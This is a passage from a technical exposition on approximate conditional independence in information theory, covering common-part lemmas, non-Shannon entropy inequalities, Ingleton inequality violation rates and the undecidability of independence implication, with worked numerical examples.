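Here β is the smallest conditional probability of any Xᵢ given the other X's, and s measures how strongly the X's influence one another. The entries of a matrix give the largest change in the distribution of each Xᵢ that changing one other variable can cause, and s is the norm of that matrix, the most it can stretch a vector. The inequality requires s to be less than 1. It suits undirected graphs because the terms on the right are the errors of A's missing edges, and the factor doesn't depend directly on n. But it excludes cases like the witnesses, where s is well above 1. With only two X's, it is also much weaker than the previous bound.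 For the noisy copies with δ = 0.01, its factor is about 64,000.

In *Higher order concentration for functions of weakly dependent random variables*, Götze, Sambale and Sinulis (2018) point out that Marton's proof needs every combination of the X's to have positive probability. Taking the minimum only over combinations that occur is not enough. In a random ordering of n objects, for instance, any n − 1 positions determine the remaining one, so every conditional probability that occurs is 1, although each object has only a 1 in n chance of being in a given place.

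### The part that B and C have in common

When some pairs of values never occur, the exact premises still imply something weaker than independence. Suppose two factories make light bulbs. Batches 1 and 2 come from the northern factory, which packs them in red or orange boxes, and batches 3 and 4 come from the southern factory, which uses blue or green ones. The probabilities are

```
            red    orange   blue   green
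batch 1     1/8     1/8      0       0
batch 2     1/8     1/8      0       0
batch 3      0       0      1/8     1/8
batch 4      0       0      1/8     1/8
```

Let A be whether a bulb lasts a year, B its batch, and C the colour of its box. Of the bulbs from the northern factory, 90% last a year, compared with 60% from the southern factory. The batch and the box colour each reveal the factory, so once one is known, the other adds no information about A. Both premises therefore hold exactly, but A still shares 0.09 bits of information with the pair (B, C).

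The exact rule can fail only in this way. Suppose we draw a line between a value of B and a value of C whenever they can occur together. The equality P(a|b) = P(a|c) holds along every line, so it holds throughout each connected group of values. Let W be the group that contains the values of B and C. Then B and C each determine W on their own, and A is independent of BC given W. In the example, the groups are the two factories. If every pair has positive probability, there is only one group, so W is constant and A ⟂ BC, which is the conclusion of the intersection rule.

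Matveev and Romashchenko (2026), in *Structural Properties of Entropic Vectors and Stability of the Ingleton Inequality*, credit this result to Studený. Information theorists call it double Markovity, and *Distributed Hypothesis Testing Against Dependence* (2026) states that the two premises hold if and only if such a W exists. *Double Markovity for quantum systems* (2026) extends the result to quantum systems, where the common part is still a classical variable.

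The entropy of the group is the Gács–Körner common information of B and C, which is one bit for the bulbs. *Common Information, Noise Stability, and Their Extensions (2022)* relates this quantity to a random process that redraws B given C, then C given B, and so on. Two values are in the same group if the process can get from one to the other.

Common information in this sense is very sensitive to rare events. Suppose one bulb in 1,000 goes into a box from the wrong factory. Every batch can now occur with every colour, so there is only one group and the common information drops from one bit to zero, even though batch and box still share 0.99 bits. The batch still makes the box irrelevant, and the premise A ⟂ B | C now has an error of only 0.0004 bits, but the conclusion's error is still 0.09 bits, more than 200 times the sum of the premises' errors.

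For any fixed distribution of B and C, Gao and Wang's theorem gives a finite factor that bounds I(A;BC|W) for every A, even when some pairs have probability zero. But that factor grows without limit as the mix-ups become rarer, because W is constant as long as any mix-ups occur. The factory would be a better choice of W, because the batch determines the factory exactly, the box leaves only 0.011 bits of uncertainty about it, and A is exactly independent of batch and box given the factory.

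### A nearly common part

Matveev and Romashchenko prove that such a W exists in general, in a sense that involves limits. If both premises have errors of at most ε times I(B;C), there is a W that B and C each nearly determine and that makes A nearly independent of both, with all errors at most a constant times √ε·I(B;C). Csirmaz gives explicit constants. For any whole number k > 1,

```
if      I(A;B|C) + I(A;C|B)  ≤  I(B;C)/k²

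then    H(W|B) + H(W|C)      ≤  I(B;C)/k
        I(A;BC|W)            ≤  2·I(B;C)/k
```

and B and C together determine W exactly. If the premises' errors add up to 1% of I(B;C), for example, then k = 10, so the bounds are 10% and 20% of I(B;C). To bring them down to 1% and 2%, the premises' errors have to be a hundred times smaller.

The earlier argument about independent copies of a distribution showed that a bound of this kind can't depend on the premises alone. This bound also depends on I(B;C), which sets its scale. When B and C share little information, the lemma allows only small errors, even if their entropies are large.

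For the bulbs with mix-ups, k can be 50. The lemma guarantees a W whose uncertainty given the batch and uncertainty given the box sum to at most 0.02 bits, with at most 0.04 bits of remaining dependence. Both values are smaller in the factory example. For the noisy copies with δ = 0.001, the report B can serve as W. The uncertainty about B given C is 0.021 bits, and given B, the toss shares 0.009 bits with the two reports. With k = 7, the lemma guarantees only upper bounds of 0.14 and 0.28 bits.

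But in general the square root is unavoidable. Matveev and Romashchenko use the lemma to bound violations of the Ingleton inequality, which relates the entropies of four variables and fails for some distributions. In one case their bound has the best possible order. If all the errors in the lemma could shrink faster than √ε, that order would improve, which is impossible.

### How to build W from copies of A

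The proof starts with the Copy Lemma, which is implicit in Zhang and Yeung's work on inequalities beyond Shannon's. It adds a variable A′ that has the same joint distribution with B and C as A does, but is independent of A given B and C:

```
P(a, b, c, a′) = P(a, b, c) · P(a′|b,c)      where P(a′|b,c) is the probability

that A has the value a′, given b and c
```

In the bulb example, A′ records whether a second bulb from the same batch, in a box of the same colour, lasts a year. Repeating the step gives a list Zᵢ of i such copies, independent of one another and of A given B and C. When i is large enough, the list almost determines the factory.

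The list cannot yet serve as W, because it also contains random variation in each test bulb that neither batch nor box determines. The Ahlswede–Körner reduction removes this variation by replacing Zᵢ with a variable Wᵢ that B and C together determine. A, B, C and their combinations have the same conditional entropies given Wᵢ as given Zᵢ. The lemma requires that B and C each nearly determine W; without this requirement, A itself could serve as W and the lemma would be trivial.

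The result is a sequence that begins with a constant W₀ and has these properties:

```
(a)   H(Wᵢ|BC) = 0
(b)   H(Wᵢ|B) ≤ i·I(A;C|B)    and    H(Wᵢ|C) ≤ i·I(A;B|C)
(c)   I(B;C|Wᵢ₊₁) = I(B;C|AWᵢ)
```

Property (b) holds because each copy adds at most I(A;C|B) to the information the list contains about C given B. After the reduction, that information equals the remaining uncertainty about Wᵢ given B. Property (c) holds because a fresh copy has the same relation to B, C and the earlier copies as A does, so adding it to the condition has the same effect as adding A.

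By (b), the uncertainty about Wᵢ given B or C grows with i, so the sequence must not be too long, but k steps are enough. The dependence I(B;C|Wᵢ) starts at I(B;C) for i = 0 and can't fall below zero, so its drops over k steps add up to at most I(B;C). At least one drop is therefore no larger than I(B;C)/k. For the i at which that step starts, (c) implies that adding A to the condition reduces the dependence between B and C by at most I(B;C)/k.

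This is enough to bound how much A still shares with B and C. The chain rule gives

```
I(A;BC|Wᵢ) = I(A;B|CWᵢ) + I(A;C|BWᵢ) + [ I(B;C|Wᵢ) − I(B;C|AWᵢ) ]
           ≤ I(A;B|C)   + I(A;C|B)   + I(B;C)/k
           ≤ I(B;C)/k²  + I(B;C)/k
```

In the second line, removing Wᵢ from the conditions can't lower the bound, because B and C together determine Wᵢ. Since i is less than k, property (b) limits the sum of the uncertainty about Wᵢ given B and the uncertainty about Wᵢ given C to at most k·I(B;C)/k² = I(B;C)/k. The result is therefore slightly better than Csirmaz's 2·I(B;C)/k.

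### What it means that W exists only in the limit

Unlike the Copy Lemma, the Ahlswede–Körner reduction does not always produce an actual random variable. It uses long runs of independent repetitions of the whole system, and its errors, divided by the length of the run, go to zero as the run gets longer. The reduction therefore guarantees an almost-entropic vector for A, B, C and W in which A, B and C keep their original entropies, but it may be impossible to compute W from a single draw of B and C.

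W can still be treated as an ordinary variable when proving linear inequalities, because a linear inequality that holds for all distributions also holds for almost-entropic vectors. Matveev and Romashchenko suggest giving W's properties to a linear-programming solver together with Shannon's inequalities. If the solver derives an inequality in which W no longer appears, that inequality holds for the original distribution, with error terms of the order of √ε·I(B;C). The lemma also extends Studený's theorem to limits. If both premises hold exactly for an almost-entropic vector, an exact common part exists, though again perhaps only as an almost-entropic vector.

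If a proof needs an actual W, for instance to sort individual bulbs by factory, one has to find it another way. One can test a candidate by computing H(W|B), H(W|C) and I(A;BC|W). B itself is a natural first candidate, because H(B|B) = 0 and I(A;BC|B) equals the premise error I(A;C|B). B works whenever C nearly determines it. When B also contains many details that C doesn't reveal, as a batch number does, one has to group its values, and the lemma gives no method for doing so.

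## Implications that are exact but have no linear bound

The intersection rule has no general bound because some distributions violate it even when its premises are exact. But an implication that holds for every distribution can also lack a linear bound. This can't happen with three variables, where a factor of 2 is always enough. With four variables, Kenig and Suciu give the following example, which they adapted from Kaced and Romashchenko:

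```
A ⟂ B,   C ⟂ D | A,   C ⟂ D | B,   B ⟂ C | D     imply     C ⟂ D
```

If B ⟂ D | C were also a premise, Zhang and Yeung's inequality would give a linear bound with a factor of 2, as in the earlier example where the linear program failed (with A and B exchanged). The exact implication holds without this fifth premise, but the linear bound doesn't.

### Power cuts and street lamps

We pick an hour at random in a town where day and night are equally long. A records whether there is a power cut, and B whether it is night. C records whether someone reads the sundial in the park, which happens only when the sun is up and a power cut has stopped the electric clocks. D records whether the street lamp is on, which happens every night unless there is a power cut.

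```
A  B  C  D    probability
0  0  0  0    1/2 − ε       ordinary day
0  1  0  1    1/2 − ε       ordinary night, lamp on
1  0  1  0    ε             power cut by day, someone reads the sundial
1  1  0  0    ε             power cut by night
```

Three of the premises hold exactly. Power cuts are as common by day as by night, so A ⟂ B. The lamp is off during a power cut, and nobody reads the sundial at other times, so either C or D is constant given each value of A, and therefore C ⟂ D | A. Similarly, C ⟂ D | B because the lamp is off by day and nobody reads the sundial at night.

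B ⟂ C | D has a small error. If the lamp is off and someone is at the sundial, it must be day, but it is nearly always day when the lamp is off, so the person's presence adds little information. The conclusion C ⟂ D has a larger error. If someone is at the sundial, the lamp must also be off, which otherwise has a probability of about one half. So with probability ε, C provides about one bit of information about D.

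```
                              ε = 0.1     ε = 0.01     ε = 0.001
I(A;B)                         0           0            0
I(C;D|A)                       0           0            0
I(C;D|B)                       0           0            0
I(B;C|D)                       0.029       0.00029      0.0000029
I(C;D)                         0.079       0.0098       0.0010
conclusion / sum of premises   2.7         34           346
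```

The conclusion's error shrinks like ε and the premises' total error like 2.9ε², so their ratio grows without limit.

### An inequality beyond Shannon's

Shannon's inequalities can't prove this implication, because any implication they prove also holds approximately with a finite factor. The vector from the failed linear program is a polymatroid counterexample. It satisfies all four premises exactly, but C and D still share one bit of information.

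In 1986, Nicholas Pippenger asked what all the linear inequalities for entropy are. Zhang and Yeung showed twelve years later that Shannon's are not the whole answer. Their inequality has a short proof that uses the Copy Lemma to add a copy E of B, which relates to C and D as B does but is independent of A and B given C and D. Let J = I(C;D) − I(C;D|E), which is how much of the information shared by C and D disappears once E is known. Then

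```
I(E;A)           ≥  J − I(C;D|A)
I(E;B)           ≥  J − I(C;D|B)
I(E;A) + I(E;B)  ≤  I(E;AB) + I(A;B)
I(E;AB)          ≤  I(E;CD)  =  J + I(E;C|D) + I(E;D|C)
```

Suppose that I(A;B) and all the conditional mutual informations on the right are small. By the first two lines, A and B each carry nearly J bits about E. By the third line, they carry nearly 2J bits together, because they are nearly independent. But E depends on A and B only through C and D, which carry only roughly J bits about it. So 2J can't be much more than J, and J must be small.

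Adding up the four lines bounds J. In the terms that contain E, we can then write B instead, because both have the same joint distribution with C and D. This gives Zhang and Yeung's inequality:

```
I(C;D) ≤ I(C;D|A) + 2·I(C;D|B) + I(A;B) + I(B;C|D) + I(B;D|C)
```

The third line is a Shannon inequality, and the others are too once E is independent of A and B given C and D. The argument goes beyond Shannon's inequalities by using the fact that such a copy always exists for a real distribution. *Exploring the entropic region* (Csirmaz, 2025) describes the general strategy, which is to look for an operation that always turns entropy vectors into entropy vectors but turns some polymatroids into vectors that violate Shannon's inequalities. Those polymatroids can't come from distributions, and translating the violated inequalities back to the original variables gives inequalities that exclude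 them. Copying has produced several hundred separate inequalities this way, and a few infinite families.

### Matúš's family and the square-root bound

Zhang and Yeung's inequality contains I(B;D|C), which isn't one of the four premises and can be large. In the power-cut example with ε = 0.01 it is 0.92 bits. In 2007, František Matúš proved a family of inequalities that reduce the weight of this term at the expense of others. For every whole number k ≥ 1,

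```
I(C;D) ≤ I(C;D|A) + (k+3)/2 · I(C;D|B) + I(A;B)
                  + (k+1)/2 · I(B;C|D) + (1/k) · I(B;D|C)
```

With k = 1 this is Zhang and Yeung's inequality. (Kenig and Suciu print k − 1 instead of k + 1, because they lost a term when they reduced Matúš's five variables to four. The coefficients here agree with those in Matveev and Romashchenko.)

The family of inequalities proves the exact implication. If the four premises are zero, the kth inequality reduces to I(C;D) ≤ I(B;D|C)/k. This holds for every k, and the right-hand side goes to zero as k grows, so I(C;D) = 0. The inequalities also hold for limits of entropy vectors, so the implication does too.

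When the premises have small errors, a larger k reduces the last term but multiplies the errors, so the best k lies in between. For ε = 0.01:

```
k                       1        10       80       1,000
bound on I(C;D)         0.92     0.094    0.023    0.145
```

The actual value is 0.0098 bits. In general, let s be the sum of the premises' errors and t = I(B;D|C). Rounding √(2t/s) up to a whole number and using it as k gives

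```
I(C;D) ≤ √(2st) + 2s
```

If B has two values, t is at most one bit, so to guarantee that C and D share at most 0.01 bits, the premises' errors must sum to at most about 0.00005 bits. The order of the bound cannot be improved, because in the example the conclusion's error is about ε when s is only 2.9ε².

### Relaxation with an error term

Kenig and Suciu proved that every implication that holds for all almost-entropic vectors has a bound of this kind. For every η > 0, however small, there is a finite λ such that every distribution satisfies

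```
I(τ) ≤ λ · ( I(σ₁) + … + I(σₘ) )  +  η · H(all variables)
```

In the four-variable example, Matúš's family lets us take η = 1/k and λ = (k+3)/2, because I(B;D|C) is at most the total entropy. Reducing η to 0.01 then raises λ to 51.5.

If the total entropy has a fixed cap, the conclusion's error must therefore go to zero along with the premises' errors. A small enough η makes the last term negligible, and for that η, accurate enough premises make the other term negligible too. But the theorem by itself gives no rate, because it puts no bound on how fast λ grows as η shrinks.

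Kenig and Suciu's earlier example, with non-negative x₁ and x₃ and x₁x₃ ≥ x₂², shows why the extra term is necessary. There, x₁ = 0 implies x₂ = 0, but no λ guarantees x₂ ≤ λx₁. The three numbers are the entries of a 2×2 positive semidefinite matrix, or equivalently a covariance matrix, with variances x₁ and x₃ and covariance x₂. With an error term, x₂ ≤ λx₁ + ηx₃ holds for all these matrices exactly when 4λη ≥ 1. For instance, η can be as small as 0.01 when λ = 25, and 0.0001 when λ = 2,500.

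The general proof uses the same duality as linear programming, but Farkas's lemma requires a cone defined by finitely many linear inequalities. If defining the cone takes infinitely many, a valid consequence may be only a limit of sums of multiples of those inequalities and the premises. The error term covers the gap between these sums and the consequence, which can be made arbitrarily small but not always zero.

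If we fix x₃ = 1, the covariance matrices fill the region x₁ ≥ x₂², whose boundary is a parabola that touches the line x₁ = 0 at a single point. Each tangent to the parabola gives a linear inequality that holds throughout the region. The exact implication follows from all these inequalities together, but not from any one of them. Matúš's inequalities play the same role for entropies. Kaced and Romashchenko use a similar picture to explain what they call essentially conditional inequalities. These inequalities hold whenever certain linear expressions in the entropies are zero, but adding multiples of those expressions as error terms never makes them hold for every distribution.

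The lack of a linear bound also implies that the cone of almost-entropic vectors for four variables has infinitely many edges, because a cone with finitely many edges would guarantee a linear bound. Matúš had already proved this using his family of inequalities.

### Inequalities that fail in the limit

A worse case occurs when a statement is true of every distribution but false of some almost-entropic vector. Zhang and Yeung proved the first example in 1997, a year before their unconditional inequality:

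```
if  I(A;B) = I(A;B|C) = 0    then    I(C;D) ≤ I(C;D|A) + I(C;D|B)
```

Other researchers conjectured that adding some multiple of I(A;B) + I(A;B|C) to the right-hand side would make the inequality hold without conditions. *On essentially conditional information inequalities* (Kaced and Romashchenko, 2011) refuted this with binary variables for which I(C;D) shrinks like ε while the right-hand side shrinks like ε².

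Their geometric example is more dramatic. Take a plane whose coordinates are integers modulo a prime q. Let C be a random non-vertical line, and let A and B be two random points on it, which may coincide. Let D be a random parabola that meets C at exactly A and B, or is tangent to C at that point if they coincide.

The two points are independent given the line, and the line and the parabola are independent given either point. Yet the line and the parabola share almost one bit of information, because they always meet, whereas a line and a parabola chosen independently would meet only about half the time. The only condition with an error is I(A;B) = 0. The points are slightly dependent because two different points on a non-vertical line can't have the same horizontal coordinate.

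```
q           I(A;B) = (log₂ q)/q     I(C;D) = 1 − 1/q
101          0.066                   0.990
1,009        0.0099                  0.9990
10,007       0.0013                  0.9999
```

In the power-cut example, the conclusion's error at least shrinks, though more slowly than the premises'. Here it rises towards a whole bit while the errors in the conditions go to zero. The total entropy also grows, from 33 bits for q = 101 to 66 bits for q = 10,007, so one might hope that a cap on the entropy would restore some bound. Kaced and Romashchenko proved that it doesn't:

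1. Fix q = 101 and draw m independent sets of a line, two points and a parabola. The variables A, B, C and D now each stand for a list of m objects.
2. Replace the list A by a shorter summary A′ that is almost independent of B. The Slepian–Wolf theorem, a classical result on data compression, guarantees that one exists and loses only about 0.066 bits per draw. So I(C;D|A′) is at most about 0.066 bits per draw.
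3. Scale the entropies back down by a factor of m. One way is to reveal the lists only with probability 1/m and otherwise set all four variables to "blank".

As m grows, both conditions come arbitrarily close to holding exactly, and the total entropy stays near 33 bits. But I(C;D) stays near 0.99 bits, while the right-hand side of the inequality is at most about 0.07.

The conclusion of this conditional inequality compares mutual informations, but adding the premises C ⟂ D | A and C ⟂ D | B gives an implication between independences, with conclusion C ⟂ D. The example of lines and parabolas shows that this implication has no linear bound either. It differs from Studený's implication, which has a factor of 1, only in having the premise A ⟂ B | C instead of A ⟂ B | CD.

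Zhang and Yeung's result is one of several about the Ingleton inequality,

```
I(C;D) ≤ I(C;D|A) + I(C;D|B) + I(A;B)
```

which Aubrey Ingleton introduced in 1971 for the ranks of sets of vectors. It does not hold for all distributions. In the power-cut example, everything on the right-hand side is zero but I(C;D) is not. Each of the following conditions is enough to make it hold for every distribution. Kaced and Romashchenko showed that all five results are essentially conditional, but only some of them are also true in the limit:

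```
condition                          for almost-entropic vectors
I(A;B) = I(A;B|C) = 0              fails
I(A;B|C) = H(C|AB) = 0             fails
I(A;B|C) = I(B;D|C) = 0            left open
I(A;C|D) = I(A;D|C) = 0            holds
I(B;C|D) = I(C;D|B) = 0            holds
```

A cap on the total entropy is enough to guarantee that small errors have small effects for the last two conditions, but not for the first two.

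### Rates for the Ingleton inequality

The table below gives upper bounds on the violation of the Ingleton inequality (how far I(C;D) exceeds the right-hand side) as the errors in these conditions shrink. Matveev and Romashchenko measure the errors against a mutual information that sets the scale. If each small term is at most ε times this scale, the violation is at most the scale times a quantity of the order shown.

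```
small terms                               scale     violation        best possible?
I(A;C|D), I(A;D|C)                        I(C;D)    √ε               not below ε^(2/3)
I(B;C|D), I(C;D|B)                        I(B;D)    √ε               yes
I(A;C|D), I(A;D|C), I(B;C|D), I(B;D|C)    I(C;D)    ε·log(1/ε)       unknown
```

The power-cut example proves that the square root in the second row is the best possible. For the first row, Kaced and Romashchenko give a family of distributions in which the small terms shrink like δ³ but the violation shrinks like 2.9δ². The bound therefore can't be of smaller order than ε^(2/3), and its true order could be anywhere between ε^(2/3) and √ε. If the rate in the last row is the best possible, no finite list of polynomial inequalities can describe the entropy vectors of four variables.

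Csirmaz replaced these orders with explicit constants in 2026. For any whole number k > 1,

```
if    I(A;C|D) + I(A;D|C) ≤ I(C;D)/k²                  violation ≤ (3/k) · I(C;D)

if    I(A;C|D) + I(A;D|C) ≤ I(C;D)/2ᵏ
and   I(B;C|D) + I(B;D|C) ≤ I(C;D)/2ᵏ                  violation ≤ (3k/2ᵏ) · I(C;D)
```

The first bound also applies to the second row of the table after renaming the variables. If the two small terms sum to 1% of I(C;D), then k = 10 and the violation is at most 30% of I(C;D). A version of Matúš's family with the same two small terms gives a bound of about 15%, so Csirmaz's constant isn't the smallest available.

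The bound is much tighter when all four terms are small. If each pair sums to I(C;D)/1,024, or about 0.1%, the second bound limits the violation to 2.9% of I(C;D), and the first limits it to 9.4%. If each pair sums to about a millionth of I(C;D), the limits are 0.006% and 0.3%, respectively.

The reason lies in the variables W₀, W₁, W₂, … from the proof of the common-part lemma. With two small terms, that proof can take k steps to find one at which I(C;D|Wᵢ) falls by at most I(C;D)/k, and each step adds to the uncertainty about Wᵢ given C or D. With four small terms, one can first make A and B play symmetric roles. The violation is then at most

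```
I(C;D|Wᵢ) − 2·I(C;D|Wᵢ₊₁)  +  2·( H(Wᵢ|C) + H(Wᵢ|D) )
```

The first part is positive only if I(C;D|Wᵢ) falls by more than half at the next step. After k such steps, the remaining value is less than I(C;D)/2ᵏ, so this proof takes about k steps to reach an accuracy that takes the other proof about 2ᵏ steps.

Square-root errors also arise for individual strings of bits, where Kolmogorov complexity (the length of the shortest program that prints a string) replaces entropy. Kolmogorov complexity depends slightly on the programming language, so exact independence has no meaning for strings and every premise is approximate. Kaced and Romashchenko chose k in Matúš's family much as above to show that the Ingleton inequality holds up to an error of order √(n·log n) if the strings have n bits in total and the small terms are of order log n. This bound is the best possible. For a million bits, log₂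 n is about 20 and √(n·log₂ n) is about 4,500.

### A bound for fixed alphabets

When a conditional inequality fails in the limit, the counterexamples need ever more values per variable. If each variable has a fixed finite alphabet, meaning a fixed list of possible values, then every implication that holds for all distributions has some bound. This follows from a compactness argument:

1. Suppose there were no such bound. Then for some c > 0 there would be a sequence of distributions on these alphabets whose premises' errors go to zero while the conclusion's error stays at or above c.
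2. A distribution on fixed alphabets is a finite list of probabilities between 0 and 1. Any sequence of such lists has a subsequence that converges to another list of the same kind, which is again a distribution.
3. Entropy is a continuous function of the probabilities. In the limiting distribution, the premises' errors are therefore exactly zero and the conclusion's error is at least c.
4. This contradicts the exact implication.

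For every c > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that if the total error of the premises is below δ, the error of the conclusion is below c. The value of δ depends on c, the implication and the number of values each variable can take, but not on how small the probabilities are.

The Łojasiewicz inequality, a theorem about polynomials on bounded sets, also gives the form of the bound. Independence is a set of polynomial equations in the probabilities, and it follows that

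```
I(τ) ≤ K · ( I(σ₁) + … + I(σₘ) )^α
```

for some finite K and some α > 0 that depend only on the implication and the alphabets. For the implication in the power-cut example, α can't be more than 1/2.

Neither argument provides usable numbers, and the alphabet sizes can matter a great deal. With q = 101, the geometric example has 10,201 possible points, 10,201 possible lines and about a million possible parabolas. The premises' errors sum to 0.066 bits, and the conclusion's error is 0.99 bits. For variables with this many values, any correct bound must allow the conclusion an error of almost a bit until the premises' errors sum to much less than 0.066 bits.

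The argument does not cover the intersection rule, because positive distributions can converge to one that violates it. But if every probability is at least some fixed m > 0, the same is true in the limit, and the argument applies. This is consistent with the explicit bound in the previous section.

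## Why no general procedure can settle every case

The semi-graphoid rules, linear programming and d-separation each settle some kinds of implication. No method settles every exact implication, and whether one can settle every approximate implication is partly open.

### No finite list of rules is enough

The four semi-graphoid rules miss some valid implications, such as Studený's implication about A, B, C and D. We could add that implication as a fifth rule, and add others as they turn up. In 1992 Studený proved that this never ends, because every finite list of valid rules misses some valid implication. The proof uses one implication for each n ≥ 3, about a variable A and a ring of variables B₁, …, Bₙ:

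```
A ⟂ B₁ | B₂,   A ⟂ B₂ | B₃,   …,   A ⟂ Bₙ | B₁     imply     A ⟂ B₂ | B₁
```

The chain rule shows that it is valid. The error of A ⟂ Bᵢ | Bᵢ₊₁ is I(A;BᵢBᵢ₊₁) − I(A;Bᵢ₊₁), and the error of the reversed statement A ⟂ Bᵢ₊₁ | Bᵢ is I(A;BᵢBᵢ₊₁) − I(A;Bᵢ). Going once round the ring subtracts each I(A;Bᵢ) exactly once in either direction, so

```
I(A;B₁|B₂) + I(A;B₂|B₃) + … + I(A;Bₙ|B₁)
   = I(A;B₂|B₁) + I(A;B₃|B₂) + … + I(A;B₁|Bₙ)
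```

If any one premise is removed, the others imply nothing new. Suppose the last one is removed, and let A be a coin toss, B₂, …, Bₙ copies of it, and B₁ a constant. Each remaining premise holds, either because it requires only that the constant B₁ be independent of A, or because its conditioning variable is a copy of A and so determines A. But A ⟂ B₂ | B₁ fails. Similar examples with copies and parities rule out every other statement that is not already among the premises.

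For any finite list of valid rules, there is a ring with more premises than any rule on the list. Each rule can use only some of the ring's premises at a time, and those imply nothing new, so the rules derive nothing new from the ring. A ring of three is already too large for the semi-graphoid rules, which have at most two premises each.

A finite list of rules can derive every valid implication if it may also derive false ones. *On the Conditional Independence Implication Problem* (Niepert, Van Gucht and Gyssens, 2008) gives a list that derives exactly the implications that pass the two-row test. One of its rules allows adding any variable to a condition, which is wrong because two independent fair coin tosses become dependent once we know whether they match. The list can still rule out implications, because a statement that it cannot derive does not follow from the premises.

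Studený's theorem is no obstacle to good bounds. By the identity above, the ring has a factor of 1 for every n.

### Encoding equations in independence statements

An infinite list of rules could still be useful if a program could generate it. In 1993 Geiger and Pearl asked whether any algorithm can decide every independence implication. Li (2022) proved in *Undecidability of Network Coding, Conditional Information Inequalities, and Conditional Independence Implication* that no such algorithm exists.

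The proof starts from a question about finite monoids. A finite monoid is a finite set of operations that includes doing nothing and, for any two operations, the result of performing one after the other. Given some equations between operations, does another equation hold in every finite monoid that satisfies them? For instance, if doing y and then x has no overall effect, then doing x and then y has none either. Logicians had already shown that no algorithm answers all such questions. Li translates each of them into an independence implication that is valid exactly when the equation follows, so an algorithm for implications would answer them too. The translation has four parts:

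1. Equal probabilities. Let X, Y and Z be pairwise independent, with each determined by the other two, like two coin tosses and their comparison. If the values x, y and z occur together, then P(x)P(z) = P(x,y,z) = P(y)P(z), so P(x) = P(y). All values of the three variables therefore have the same probability.
2. Addition. Start with three jointly independent variables A₁, A₂ and A₃, and add A₁₂, A₁₃, A₂₃ and A₁₂₃. Requiring the conditions of part 1 for six triples, such as A₁, A₂ and A₁₂, makes it possible to relabel the values so that A₁₂ = A₁ + A₂, A₁₂₃ = A₁ + A₂ + A₃, and so on. The addition obeys the usual laws, as it does for hours on a clock. For example, (a + b) + c = a + (b + c), because A₁₂ and A₃ determine A₁₂₃, and so do A₁ and A₂₃.
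3. Operations. A variable U = A₁ − g(A₂) represents an operation g that respects addition, meaning that g(a + b) = g(a) + g(b). Further independences and functional dependencies force U to have this form. Operations of this kind are enough to represent any finite monoid.
4. Equations. Let U₁ = A₁ − g₁(A₂), U₂ = A₂ − g₂(A₃) and U₃ = A₁ − g₃(A₃). Then U₁ + g₁(U₂) = A₁ − g₁(g₂(A₃)), so U₁ and U₂ determine U₃ exactly when g₃ is the same as g₂ followed by g₁.

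On a clock with five hours, for example, tripling a number and then doubling it multiplies it by 6, which leaves it unchanged. If g₂ is tripling and g₁ is doubling, then U₁ + 2U₂ = A₁ − 6A₃ = A₁ − A₃, so the functional dependency holds when g₃ leaves every number unchanged.

Kühne and Yashfe (2022) independently proved the same result in *On entropic and almost multilinear representability of matroids*. They use matroids, which are polymatroids whose values are all whole numbers and are at most 1 for single variables. From a list of equations in a group, they construct a finite set of matroids. At least one of these matroids is a multiple of an entropy vector exactly when some finite group satisfies the equations without making a chosen element trivial. No algorithm can decide whether such a group exists.

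A systematic search can find every false implication, because for each alphabet size an algorithm can decide whether there is a counterexample. If a program could also list every valid implication, we could run both searches side by side and decide every case. Since no procedure can decide every case, no program can list all the valid implications. Any list of valid rules that a program can generate, even an infinite one, therefore misses some of them.

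For a fixed number of variables, there are only finitely many possible implications, so a complete table of answers exists even if nobody knows it. Matúš and Studený completed the classification for four variables in the 1990s. The theorem rules out any single algorithm that works for every number of variables.

### Two graphs instead of one

Checking d-separation in a single directed graph takes time proportional to the number of arrows. But two experts may draw different, correct graphs of the same variables. The graph A → B → C implies A ⟂ C | B, and the graph A → C ← B implies A ⟂ B. Together the two graphs imply A ⟂ C, which neither implies alone.

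Li (2024) proved in *A Pair of Bayesian Network Structures has Undecidable Conditional Independencies* that no algorithm can decide whether two graphs together imply a particular conditional independence, even one between two single variables given a third. The 2022 theorem didn't show this, because its encoding needs more graphs as the list of equations grows. To use only two graphs, Li puts functional dependencies on sufficient statistics (the part of one variable that contains all its information about another) instead of on the variables themselves. No algorithm can decide whether two graphs together imply a third graph, either.

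In principle, one can write down two specific, enormous graphs and an independence statement for which the usual axioms of set theory, if consistent, can neither prove nor disprove the implication.

### What remains decidable

Several important kinds of premise still allow an algorithm:

```
premises                               method                       bound on the error
saturated, functional dependencies     two-row test                 factor: size of smaller side
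marginal                               semi-graphoid rules          factor: size of smaller side
one directed graph                     d-separation                 factor 1
one conditional mutual independence    canonical forms              factor 1 if no groups overlap
any, if all alphabets are bounded      polynomial equations         a power of the premises' error
```

A conditional mutual independence states that several groups of variables are jointly independent given some others. Guo, Yeung and Guo (2026), in *Characterizations of Conditional Mutual Independence*, found a necessary and sufficient condition for one such statement to imply another. The groups may overlap, which complicates the problem. For instance, if the pairs (Z₁,Z₂) and (Z₁,Z₃) are independent given Y, then Z₁ is independent of itself given Y, so Y must determine Z₁. Guo and colleagues rewrite each statement in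 a canonical form that is the same for all equivalent statements.

If the groups don't overlap, a directed graph can express the same premise. Its arrows run from the conditioning variables to every group and between variables in the same group, but not from one group to another. The projection argument then gives a factor of 1 when we measure the premise's error as the graph's Bayes-net error.

When every variable has a fixed maximum number of values, each independence becomes a set of polynomial equations in finitely many probabilities, so Tarski's algorithm for real numbers can decide the implication. But n binary variables already have 2ⁿ joint probabilities. Makowski (2024), in *On the Complexity of the Conditional Independence Implication Problem With Bounded Cardinalities*, proved that the problem is co-NEXPTIME-hard, even if all variables are binary. It is at least as hard as every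 problem whose "no" answers have certificates checkable in exponential time, so no algorithm can solve all cases in polynomial time. The best known upper bound is that exponential memory is enough to solve it.

Makowski's proof encodes the question of whether a given set of tiles can cover a k × k grid when only certain tiles may be neighbours. Because k is written in binary, a short input can describe a huge grid. Makowski adapts the encoding from *The Undecidability of Conditional Affine Information Inequalities and Conditional Independence Implication with a Binary Constraint* (Li, 2021), which showed that conditional independence implication is undecidable when one variable must be binary and the others are unrestricted. Bounding only some of the alphabets therefore does not guarantee that the problem is decidable.

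An implication that holds for small alphabets may fail for larger ones. Suppose that A, B, C and D are pairwise independent and that any two of them determine the other two. If each takes at most two values, they must all be constant, so the conclusion A ⟂ BC holds. With three values, we can choose A and B independently and uniformly from 0, 1 and 2, and let C = A + B and D = A + 2B, with sums taken modulo 3. The premises still hold, but B and C determine A, so the conclusion's error is log₂ 3, about 1.58 bits.

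### What this means for approximate implication

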